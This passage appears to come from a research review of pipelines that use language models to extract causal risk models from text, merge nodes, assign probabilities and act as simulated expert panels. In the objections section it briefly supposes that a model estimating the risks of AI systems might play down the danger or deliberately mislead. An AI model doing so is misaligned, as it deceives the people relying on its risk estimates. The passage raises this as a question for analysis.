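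Comparing the spelling of labels takes little compute but is unreliable. When Saklad and colleagues tried using code to tidy the node names in their benchmark, it merged distinct ones such as GDP and GNP. Many pipelines therefore start with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that labels with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model then has to compare only the labels with similar embeddings instead of every pair, which would mean 40,470 comparisons for just 285 labels.

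*SocraticKG* (2026), a method for building graphs of facts from text, sorts the embeddings into clusters and looks for the closest matches within each cluster. A language model then chooses one name for each set of synonyms. Searching within clusters saves a lot of computation, but two names for the same event are never compared if they fall in different clusters.

Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, applied a similar idea to a risk model. The pipeline was a proof of concept for a weekend hackathon, and its source was a 2024 policy report on biodefense. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the report and wrote about 50 causal chains, each with one source, one to five intermediate steps and one outcome. A program then merged their nodes in a loop:

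1. It finds the pair of labels with the most similar embeddings among those it has not yet tried, comparing sources only with sources, intermediate steps with intermediate steps and outcomes with outcomes.
2. A language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) reads both labels and their chains and proposes one label to replace them.
3. A separate call to the same language model scores the merge from 0 to 10 without seeing the reasons for the proposal. The scoring guide gives near-synonyms 8 or 9, and different phases of one process 3 or 4.
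4. The program accepts the merge if the score is at least 8 and the merge creates no loop. Otherwise it never tries that pair again.

Marx tested the scoring call on 50 pairs that should merge and 50 that should not. It accepted 74% of the good pairs and 16% of the bad ones. Marx considers these test sets too small and warns that the model may agree with itself too often because it both proposes and scores the merges. The 16% error rate also does not apply to the real run, in which the program tried about 1,500 pairs and merged only about 20. If it had accepted 16% of the bad pairs, it would have made more than 200 merges.

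Some of those 20 merges did what Marx intended, such as joining "contact tracing collapses" in one chain to "contact tracing collapse" in another. But judging from the labels before and after the run, most joined neighbouring steps of a single chain. In one case, the transport of a contagious patient and the infection of the ambulance crew became one event, although under the scoring guide they should have stayed separate. Yet "human pathogen spillover" and "animal-to-human pathogen spillover" were not merged. Marx's diagram of the method shows pairs from different chains, and a rule allowing only such pairs to merge would have prevented most of the doubtful merges.

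Marx is not an expert on biological risk, could not judge the quality of the extracted chains, and advises against basing decisions on the results. Safety filters also repeatedly blocked the prompts, so the graph may be missing risks that triggered the filters.

A fixed rule can replace the scoring call. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) uses an ontology, a fixed list of the kinds of things that a graph may contain. Its pipeline merges two nodes if they belong to the same class and their details do not conflict, so a reader can see why a merge happened. This rule would keep an attack in 2024 apart from an attack in 2025, but it would merge "an attack in the spring" with "an attack that cost $2 million" because the two descriptions do not conflict.

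The rule also needs an ontology to start from. Jackson and colleagues suggest that MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the steps attackers take, is a good starting point for cybersecurity. They know of no equivalent for loss of control over AI.

### How much detail to keep

Marx's loop has no natural stopping point. With a lower threshold, it would keep merging until only broad labels such as "outbreak" were left. Marx tracked several signals, including the number of nodes and the similarity of the best remaining pair, but found it unclear which should stop the loop. Marx now thinks the threshold of 8 was too strict to show much reduction.

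The choice matters even more when the claims come from a whole literature. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025), by Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer, used a language model to turn more than 44,000 working papers from 1980 to 2023 into graphs of economic concepts. With these graphs, they tracked the field over time and found that the share of claims based on causal methods, such as randomised trials, rose from roughly 4% in 1990 to nearly 28% in 2020.

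Matching every concept to a short fixed list of topics would make thousands of papers easy to compare, but it would lose detail. If inflation and deflation came under one topic, a claim that a policy raises prices and a claim that it lowers them could end up on the same arrow.

*CSQL* (2026), which turns documents into a database of causal claims, loaded a data set from Garg and Fetzer's project, but few of its claims merged. The 265,656 claims became 260,777 distinct links between 295,459 concepts. At least 98% of the links therefore rest on a single claim, so the database provides little evidence about whether economists agree on them.

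Some of this separation exists because papers often discuss different things, not because claims failed to merge. Saklad and colleagues found that 92.9% of the concepts in the ReCITE benchmark, which covers 17 fields, appear in only one paper. They also note that a graph can be valid at many levels of abstraction.

Adding detail to a model also adds parameters to estimate and possible dependencies between them. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that complex models are justified where evidence is sparse, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

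Two nodes can reasonably be merged if no decision under consideration would affect one and not the other. If the hospital is only deciding about backups, "an employee opens a malicious email" and "criminals steal a supplier's password" can be merged into "ransomware gets in". If it is choosing between staff training and tighter supplier access, they have to stay separate. The merged node should keep the original labels and their sources, so that someone facing a different decision can split it.

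### Causes that act together

After merging, a node may have parents from several chains. The merged model needs to represent whether each parent can cause the event alone or several are needed together. Marx's pipeline does not record this. It has a language model, standing in for an expert, give each node one probability, which applies whenever any parent is active.

Asking the language model for a single probability that applies when any parent condition holds takes much less work than filling in a full conditional probability table, but it can produce large errors. For example, suppose a harm occurs exactly when two independent conditions both hold, and each has a probability of 0.5. Both hold 25% of the time, but at least one holds 75% of the time. If the language model gives the harm a probability of 1 when any parent condition holds, the estimated risk is three times the true risk.

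The language model could compensate by answering one third, which brings the total back to 25%. The risk model would still be wrong about prevention, because removing one condition makes the harm impossible, but the risk model would still give a risk of about 17% (0.5 × 1/3).

The same thing happens in the hospital example. The chance of losing the records, given ransomware, backup failure or both, is about 0.117. Offline backups are worth about $84,000 a year in a model with only that number, and $114,000 in a model with the full table. If the backups cost $100,000, a hospital relying on the first model would wrongly turn them down.

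The chain format makes it likely that merging will turn an "and" in the text into an "or". Each of Marx's chains starts from a single source, so a sentence saying that ransomware and backup failure together destroy the records does not fit in one chain. An extractor would probably write two, one for each cause, and the two causes would become alternatives when the program merges their outcomes. To avoid this, the extractor could label groups of parents as joint or alternative causes when it processes the sentence.

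### Ranking the nodes

Marx uses the finished graph to decide which nodes deserve attention. One ranking, betweenness centrality, counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a node, and ignores probabilities. The other two rankings use them. Birnbaum importance compares the expected harm when event X happens with the expected harm when it does not:

`I_B(X) = E[H | X = 1] − E[H | X = 0]`

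H is the harm and E means the expected value. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) measures how much it would help to learn the uncertain probability of X, written θ, before choosing an option a:

`EVPPI(X) = min_a E[H(a)] − E_θ[ min_a E[H(a) | θ] ]`

The term before the minus sign is the expected harm if someone picks the best option now. The term after it is the average harm if they learn θ before picking. If they would pick the same option whatever they learned, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

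The hospital's three-node network, with its full table, shows how the rankings can disagree. As before, losing the records costs $10 million. Offline backups cost $100,000 a year, which counts towards the harm, and cut the chance of backup failure to 0.01. Two probabilities are now uncertain. The probability of ransomware is equally likely to be 0.18 or 0.22, and the probability of backup failure is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18.

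| | Ransomware gets in | Backups fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if it happens | $1,600,000 | $1,480,000 |
| Expected harm if it does not | $19,000 | $208,000 |
| Birnbaum importance | $1,581,000 | $1,272,000 |
| Saving from ruling it out | $316,000 | $127,000 |
| EVPPI | $0 | $44,000 |

Ransomware has the higher Birnbaum importance, but learning its exact probability is worth nothing because the hospital should buy the backups at either value. Testing the existing backups is worth up to $44,000. Without a test, the hospital should buy, at an expected cost of $321,000 compared with $335,000 for doing nothing. If a test showed a failure rate of 0.02, the hospital could skip the purchase, at an expected cost of $233,000. If the test showed 0.18, it would buy, again at an expected cost of $321,000. The average with a test is $277,000, compared with $321,000 without one.

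Preventing an event completely reduces expected harm by the event's Birnbaum importance multiplied by its probability. For ransomware, that is 0.2 × $1,581,000, or about $316,000. Marx describes Birnbaum importance alone as the reduction, which overstates it because the measure ignores how likely the event was, and the overstatement is very large for very rare events.

Marx estimated expected harm from 1,000 simulated runs of the model. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring in any of those runs, so a ranking based on these estimates could easily miss the most extreme harms.

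### Feedback loops

Two texts that each describe a one-way influence can together describe a loop. One might say that fear of rivals leads AI companies to cut safety testing, and the other that less testing means faster releases, which increase the fear of rivals. Marx's program would not close this loop. After merging the two "less testing" nodes, it would reject the merge of the two "fear of rivals" nodes, leaving one at the start of the chain and one at the end. The loop would break wherever the labels were least alike, and the finished graph would not show the break.

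Loops may be common in the texts that people want to model. Of the reference diagrams that Saklad and colleagues collected, 90.4% contain at least one loop, and the median diagram has eight. Their search targeted causal loop diagrams, so the share in risk reports is surely lower. Language models did about as well on diagrams with loops as on the 28 without. Extracting loops therefore seems no harder than extracting other structures, and the loops are lost when the result is put into a Bayesian network, which cannot contain them.

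One way around this, which Jackson and colleagues mention, is to give each event a date. Fear of rivals leads to less testing and faster releases in the same year, which increase the fear of rivals the next year. Since no arrow runs backward in time, there is no loop. Over five years the three events become 15 nodes, which need 29 probabilities if these can change every year, or seven if they stay the same. Jackson and colleagues say that modelling change over time substantially raises the number of parameters and the uncertainty. They also mention updating a static model often, or simulating the people and organisations involved.

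A pipeline that takes none of these routes should still list the merges it rejected because of a loop. The program already detects each one, so keeping the list takes almost no extra work.

### When authors disagree

Merging can also make disagreement look like agreement. The early version of the Causal Claims Knowledge Graph, Garg and Fetzer's public website, does not separate positive, negative and null effects. One paper finding that a policy raises employment and another finding no effect would produce the same arrow, and a reader might take them for two confirmations. According to the site, its makers aim to add this information, and *CSQL* describes the project's data set as recording the sign of each effect.

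*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) keeps conflicts visible by using support links to connect documents about the same specific fact and conflict links to connect documents that give incompatible accounts of it. A risk model could link individual claims in the same way. For example, a conflict link could connect the claim that lack of skill holds attackers back with the claim that fear of prosecution does.

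Another option is to average the graphs. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) does this by recording, for each pair of nodes, the combined weight for a link and for each direction. If two of three equally weighted graphs have an arrow from A to B and the other has no link, the merged graph gives the arrow a weight of two thirds. This works only once all the graphs share the same nodes. Even then, a weight of one half could mean either that everyone is unsure or that half the authors are certain of the link and the other half deny it.

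Averaging the probabilities inside the nodes causes a further problem. Suppose a harm requires two conditions, which two authors both consider independent. One author gives each condition a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. Their estimates of the harm are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. But if a program first averages the probability of each condition, it gets 0.5 for both, and the merged model gives the harm a probability of 0.25. The result is lower because averaging each condition separately discards the fact that the author who thinks one condition likely also thinks the other likely.

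Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field should expect to need several models, partly because different questions need different models. A model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold should represent clearly what happens near the threshold, while a model for choosing safeguards has to get the causal paths right. Several models also help when the right structure is uncertain. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in those estimates should rise, and if they don't, the difference shows which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues add that models can give different estimates of a risk and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which may be enough to make a decision.

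Merging models can hide disagreements between authors, as the sentence about economic incentives shows. One author may think that developers skip safety methods that work, while another thinks that research on the methods is underfunded. A law requiring the methods would cut the risk from 0.7 to 0.4 in the first author's model and leave it at 0.7 in the second's. Averaging the two gives 0.55, which neither author believes. Keeping the models separate makes it clear that the law's effect depends on whether developers skip methods that work, which someone could investigate.

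Agreement between extracted models is weaker evidence than Jackson and colleagues' argument suggests. If one language model extracted all of them, it may have filled the gaps in each with the same assumptions. The source texts may also cite one another. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting and epidemiology, where researchers weight each model by how well it predicts, but there is no record of outcomes for catastrophic AI risks from which to set the weights.

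Several models are also harder to use than one, and comparing them requires that they define their outcomes in the same way. Meyer intends AMTAIR's networks for comparing worldviews, which has the same requirement. A reasonable compromise is to merge freely within one author's work, where two labels probably mean the same thing, and to keep different authors' models separate but give them the same definitions of the final harm and the policies under discussion.

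## Assigning probabilities

A probability in an extracted model can come from three sources. The author may state it. The author may use a word such as "likely", which the extractor has to translate into a number. If the text offers neither, the language model supplies a value from its own knowledge. Suppose a report on the hospital contains only this:

> Last year ransomware got into one in five hospitals in the region. If the backups fail during an attack, the hospital will probably lose its records.

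The hospital's network needs six numbers:

| Number needed | What the passage offers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gets in: 0.2 | "one in five hospitals" | Stated |
| Records lost, given ransomware and backup failure: 0.70 | "will probably lose" | Translated |
| Backups fail: 0.1 | Nothing | Supplied by the language model |
| Records lost, given ransomware only: 0.10 | Nothing | Supplied by the language model |
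| Records lost, given backup failure only: 0.01 | Nothing | Supplied by the language model |
| Records lost, given neither: 0.001 | Nothing | Supplied by the language model |

Even the stated number requires some judgment, because last year's rate for the region may not hold for this hospital next year. More than half of the hospital's 3.4% risk comes from attacks in which the backups work, and the passage gives no probability of losing the records in that case. All six numbers look alike once they are in the network, so a reader may mistake the 3.4% for the report's own estimate. A pipeline can prevent this by storing each number's source beside it, with a quotation for the stated and translated numbers.

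Even probabilities that a source states outright can be copied incorrectly. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI assigns probabilities of 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95 to its six premises, and their product is about 0.05. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer lists 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65 for Carlsmith's argument. All of these values except 0.50 appear in Carlsmith's list, but several are assigned to a different premise, and their product is 0.064, not the 5% that Meyer gives. A program that only checked whether each figure appears somewhere in the report could well accept all six, so it would also have to check that each figure is assigned to the right premise.

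### AMTAIR's probability prompt

AMTAIR assigns probabilities in a second prompt, after it has extracted the structure. The prompt, printed in *AMTAIR*, describes the language model as an expert in probabilistic reasoning and instructs it to "estimate" the probabilities of every statement. It has slots for the list of probability questions and the ArgDown structure but not for the source text, and it does not mention the author.

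Meyer's notebook lists the probability step as a second API call, a separate request to the language model. Nothing carries over from the first request, so the model sees the paper in this step only if the code sends it again. Otherwise it has only the node names and their short descriptions, which leave out most of the author's hedges, and it has to estimate the probabilities from those.

Meyer writes that the model used Carlsmith's explicit estimates where they were available. Carlsmith's report is well known, so GPT-4 or Claude could have remembered the figures from training rather than taken them from the text. A simple test would be to change one figure in the paper and see whether the network changes too.

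AMTAIR's network gives decisions to deploy potentially misaligned AI systems an overall probability of 0.70, which is not among the six probabilities that Carlsmith assigns. The language model probably supplied this number. The sample entry in the prompt also begins with 0.7, which may be a coincidence. Later in the chapter, Meyer attributes a 0.7 chance of deploying a misaligned system to "Carlsmith's original model" and uses it as the baseline for estimating what the certification rule would achieve.

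The numbers may also change from run to run. In *Prompt Engineering*, Meyer sets the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, to 0.3 for the structure and 0.5 for the probabilities. Running the second prompt several times would show how much each number varies, and one that varies a lot probably has little support in the text.

### Words of probability

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

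Kent proposed fixed meanings in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take 10. Kent treated "likely" as a synonym of "probable". Other institutions have since chosen other ranges, and the differences grow quickly when an argument has several steps. If an author calls each of six steps "likely", given the one before, the probability of reaching the end is the chosen value raised to the sixth power:

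| Reading of "likely" | One step | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | 63–87% | 6–43% |
| US intelligence agencies today | 55–80% | 3–26% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% | 8–100% |
| Reasonable readers of Carlsmith, according to Meyer | 70–80% | 12–26% |

In the bottom row, readers who differ by 10 percentage points on each step differ by more than a factor of two on the whole chain, because each reader makes the same choice at every step. If each step were read as 0.7 or 0.8 at random, high and low readings would partly cancel, and the result would fall between 0.15 and 0.20 about 78% of the time. A pipeline that always translates "likely" the same way should therefore treat that translation as one uncertain quantity and recalculate the whole model with a lower and a higher value.

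Meyer first translated each probability word into a fixed number, such as 0.7 for "likely". The results were "nonsensical" when authors used these words in their own way. Meyer notes that "significant" might mean 10% in one context and 60% in another. Many official reports define their probability words in a footnote or appendix, so an extractor should look for a definition before translating the words. If there is none, the author may have given both a word and a number for the same claim, which provides at least one point of comparison.

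Some phrases can't be translated into a single probability. The hand-made structure in *Bucknall Case Study* has one cybersecurity node, described as "Probably enhances Cyber-Attack-Offense, may intensify cyber warfare", where "probably" and "may" apply to different claims. In *The Validation Frontier*, Meyer gives a correlation of about 0.6 between the two human extractors' probabilities, which differed by up to 30 points (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall exactly together). Meyer also writes there that AMTAIR's probabilities came within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. But the main chapter lists comprehensive validation as future work, and neither it nor *The Validation Frontier* explains how the 70% was measured.

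*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belém, Kelly et al., 2024) gave ten language models statements in which a speaker expresses some degree of confidence, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven gave answers similar to people's, but whether the statement was true affected the models' answers much more than people's. An extractor may therefore read "likely" as a higher number when the language model agrees with the author. A pipeline can reduce this risk by replacing the events with neutral placeholders ("event A will likely lead to event B") before it asks for a probability, although that also removes context that a human reader would use.

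A language model meant to translate a text's wording into probabilities may instead reproduce numbers from its training data, as probably happened in AMTAIR's smallest example. The text says that when it rains, "we usually don't run the sprinkler", and the network gives the sprinkler a 0.01 chance of running in the rain. Few people would take "usually don't" to mean 99% of the time, but 0.01 is one of the textbook figures for that network.

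Translating words into numbers also leaves half of each causal link without a probability. "Ransomware will probably lead to lost records" gives the probability of the loss if there is an attack, but the network also requires the probability of the loss if there is no attack. A chain of six "likely" steps provides six of the eleven numbers required, and the text says nothing about the other five. Setting those five to zero gives the 0.12 in the table. If the language model instead sets each to 0.1, so that every event after the first has a small chance of happening without the one before it, the final probability is 0.28. That change is larger than the change from reading "likely" as 0.8 instead of 0.7.

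### Language models as a source of numbers

Since a text rarely provides all the probabilities a risk model needs, most pipelines have to get some of them elsewhere. Collecting them from experts is slow, so researchers have started using language models to estimate them.

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) uses a language model to produce a prior distribution, which is a range of plausible values with a weight on each, rather than a single number, for every parameter of a simple predictive model. It rewords the question many times, combines the answers, and updates the result with the available real data. With little data, the resulting models had much lower errors than models that started without such knowledge. Capstick and colleagues estimate that the method saved more than six months of collecting labelled data when they used it to detect urinary tract infections in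 people with dementia from sensors in their homes.

The method suits risk models because the language model's estimate loses influence as evidence arrives. Suppose the model gives the hospital a 0.2 chance of a ransomware attack, and the pipeline treats this as if it were worth 10 hospital-years of experience. If a regional survey then finds 4 attacks in 40 hospital-years, the updated estimate is (2 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.12, close to the survey's rate of 0.10. Most nodes in a model of catastrophic AI risk have no survey, so their probabilities stay at the language model's original estimates.

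Language models can also fill in the probability tables of a Bayesian network directly. In 2025, researchers tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on published networks from fields such as medicine and finance, and compared the answers with the original tables. The models did better than random or uniform tables, which are weak baselines. Some of the published networks are probably in the models' training data, as the sprinkler example clearly is, so the results may overstate how well the models would fill in a new network.

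SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has gone furthest in applying the idea to AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate each factor without AI. Experts then estimate how it would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on a test of hacking skill. Each estimate has a most likely value and a range, and a simulation draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of total damage.

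Few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators, but only after comparing them with human experts. A companion paper by Barrett and colleagues applies the method to cyberattacks, using both human experts and language models told to answer as a particular kind of specialist. People built the structure of the risk models, and one specialist reviewed the language models' estimates. In AMTAIR, by contrast, the same kind of language model chooses the nodes and then assigns their probabilities. With SaferAI's method, the reader at least knows that the numbers are not quoted from anyone. But a single reviewer is a weak check on so many estimates, particularly if the reviewer sees the model's number before forming an opinion.

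### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is the most thorough test of simulated experts so far. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts independently give estimates and reasons. A mediator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Three rounds usually take three to four months.

In Lorenz and Fritz's version, language models take every role. For the cybersecurity panel, the model is told to adopt five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each receives the same evidence and returns an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. Another language model acts as mediator and summarises the arguments for higher and lower values without recommending one. The personas then revise their answers.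 Repeating one of SaferAI's studies this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

#### Quantities with known answers

Nobody knows the true value of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz began with ones they could check. They took three public benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others.

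| Benchmark | Correlation with the true values (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Average error from guessing the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Llama-4 Maverick, the only one of the five models without extended reasoning, was clearly worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74 and an average error of 10.8 points. These tests used a single round, so they measure how well a panel of personas performs but not whether the mediator and the revisions help.

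When Lorenz and Fritz then withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers, the correlations fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With all the information restored, the same measure was 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. The BountyBench figure is below the 0.97 in the table because this measure compares agents only within one type of task. Patching software is far easier for AI agents than finding flaws, and telling the two apart already produces a high overall correlation. The negative correlations probably arose because panels without names guessed close to the mean of the remaining results. Always guessing that mean produces a perfect negative correlation, because hiding a high result lowers the mean of the rest.

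Most of the improvement came from naming the agents, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. A persona who knew the names reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet but stronger than o3-mini, and placed it between them. The experiment shows that a language model can place a system correctly on a scale of similar systems when it knows, or can read, how capable they are. Estimating a step in a risk model is usually harder, because there is seldom a list of 20 similar cases with known answers.

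The models may have seen some results in training, so Lorenz and Fritz asked them for Cybench results without any context. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times the panels' errors. On results published after each model's training data ended, the panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Simple recall therefore cannot explain the panels' scores. However, some of the supplied descriptions contain hints. The Cybench description of Claude 4 Opus mentions a "higher success rate", which would help a panel estimate that rate.

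The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their point estimates. The ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. SaferAI's kind of simulation draws values from such ranges, so it will underestimate the probability of extreme damage if they are too narrow.

#### Comparison with human panels

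For quantities without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts. In the first of the three studies, by Murray's group, experts estimated the chance that someone could develop working malware with the help of a language model, at five levels of AI ability. The chance without AI was 25%. GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the other human panel, so its closeness to the first is weak evidence of accuracy.

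The second study was Barrett and colleagues' ransomware model, in which nine experts estimated ten quantities. The simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities, but not for counts. These are the estimates for the most capable AI system considered:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
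| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in all | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The bottom row is the product of the other two, as in SaferAI's method, although multiplying medians is only a rough guide. Opus 4.1's estimate was about six times the human experts' on one quantity and about twice theirs on the other, and the product is 13 times as high. The simulated experts' written reasons did not explain the difference. Both panels mentioned the same limits, such as law enforcement and market saturation, but gave very different numbers.

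The largest gap between the simulated panels and the human experts on any question about damage came from the question's wording. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts all started from $550,000. Four of the five personas in each simulated panel started from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000, which is arguably the better reading of the words. But the risk model already had a separate step for whether the victim pays, so using $165,000 would have counted the 30% twice and put the expected ransom at about $50,000. When Lorenz and Fritz stated that the amount applied only to victims who pay, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, while Opus 4.1's still rose to 1.7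 times the human median at the highest level.

An extractor could easily cause the same confusion, since AMTAIR's code generates questions that contain only node names and their states. For example, "What is the probability for Records_Lost if Ransomware gets in?" leaves out whether the backups are working. One way to catch such problems is to have the language model restate each question in its own words, including its assumptions about the other nodes, before it answers.

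The discussion among the personas made this error worse. In the Opus 4.1 panel, only one persona had started from $550,000. After reading in the mediator's summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, it treated its own estimate as an outlier and lowered it from $575,000 to $275,000. The Opus personas' written reasons never mentioned the 30%, which appeared only in the model's reasoning traces (the text it produces before answering), so a reviewer who read only the written reasons would have missed the cause.

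The third study estimated how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm from the human experts. For 2300, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate was still about half the human figure, while the Opus 4.1 panel's was close to it. Lorenz and Fritz also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with measurements made after the original study, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The measurements differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 mm, but the estimate for 2300 under high warming fell by 237 mm. The new evidence clearly changed the panel's estimates, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that it changed them by the right amount.

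### Accuracy on questions that have answers

Forecasting tournaments also provide evidence, because their questions eventually have answers. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in such tournaments, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench, while the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. The leading models are now much stronger than GPT-4.5, so the gap on such questions has probably become very small or disappeared.

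This makes it reasonable to take a language model's estimates seriously, but tournament questions differ from the nodes of a risk model. A typical question asks whether something will happen within weeks or months, and news about it keeps arriving. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a node usually asks for a rate under assumed conditions, such as how often an attacker with certain skills would defeat a certain defence. One success or failure is consistent with many rates.

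### Objections to simulated experts

The most serious objection is that estimates of rare events cannot be checked. Lorenz and Fritz accept this and propose that a reliable estimator should at least be accurate on similar quantities that people can measure and respond to relevant evidence. Passing these tests does not show that the estimates nobody can check are right. The benchmark results they used are also mostly ordinary percentages, and an average error of 5 percentage points matters much more for a rare event. In the hospital example, the chance of losing the records with no attack and working backups is 0.1%. If an estimator put this one probability 5 points too high, the hospital's estimated total risk would rise from 3.4% to 7.0%.

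Murray and colleagues suggest partly checking a risk model by comparing its predictions with actual losses from one year to the next. If the model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the increase does not appear, someone can investigate why. This works for fraud and ransomware, which happen every day. They note that for catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, the absence of past events can at most set an upper bound on the probability.

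A second objection is that the errors of simulated experts are correlated. In the ransomware study, personas running on the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. In Murray's malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the average estimate by only 2 to 3 points. Five personas are therefore much closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, and their agreement after discussion is not evidence that their estimates are right.

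Shared errors also compound along a chain, just as a shared reading of "likely" does. If a language model's estimate is 5 percentage points too high on each of six steps whose true probability is 0.7, its estimate for the whole chain will be 0.18 instead of 0.12. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between different language models, which indicate uncertainty better than the final spread does. Using models from several developers helps, but it does not make the estimates independent, because the models have all learned from much of the same text.

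The third objection is that having a language model estimate the risks of systems like itself is circular. The model might, for example, play down the danger. The ransomware results give no sign of a general tendency to do so, since Opus 4.1 expected AI to help attackers far more than the human experts did, and GPT-5.1 expected it to help only slightly less than they did. But two models are too few to rule out such a tendency, and a deliberately misleading model would presumably be harder to detect.

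A more practical worry is that the model estimates the effects of future systems from information about past ones. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors on an agent that outperformed every agent they had been shown. Risk assessments often concern new systems that are more capable than any before them. The simulated panels' estimates also diverged from those of the human experts, and from each other, as the assumed AI became more capable.

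The most important circularity for extraction is that a language model has probably been trained on Carlsmith's report, responses to it and many other estimates of the same risk. If the model supplies a probability that agrees with Carlsmith's, it may only be reproducing his. In that case, presenting the number as independent support would count one person's opinion twice. Leaving the report out of the prompt does not solve this, because the report is probably still in the training data. It is safer to use the model's probabilities only to see what an author's argument implies, and to look elsewhere for evidence that the argument is right.

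Some critics doubt that people or models should estimate a risk step by step. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter argued that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if they were told what the AI system can do and asked directly for the annual damage. The commenter thought this was especially clear when the experts know more about the system than just its benchmark scores. Jakub Krys, one of Barrett's co-authors, agreed that relying on only two benchmarks is "probably the main limitation" of the current approach. Some experts had complained that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. Krys wrote that the team is adding other evidence, such as incident reports and more realistic tests.

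It is useful to check an extracted model against the author's direct estimate of the final outcome. Suppose that six "likely" steps multiply to 0.12, but the author elsewhere puts the outcome at 2%. The author may use "likely" for something nearer 50%, which would give 0.016, or the extractor may have missed a step that makes the outcome much less probable. The mismatch shows that the extracted numbers do not yet represent the author's view, but not which explanation is true or which step a policy should target.

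## Checking an extracted model against its source and its own arithmetic

Five checks on an extracted model need little more than the source text and some arithmetic, and each catches errors that the others miss. One compares the model's final probability with the author's estimate.

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every node, edge and number to a passage | Invented items, numbers the language model supplied | A real passage attached to the wrong item |
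| Recompute the totals from the tables | Swapped, miscopied or outdated totals | Wrong tables with totals to match |
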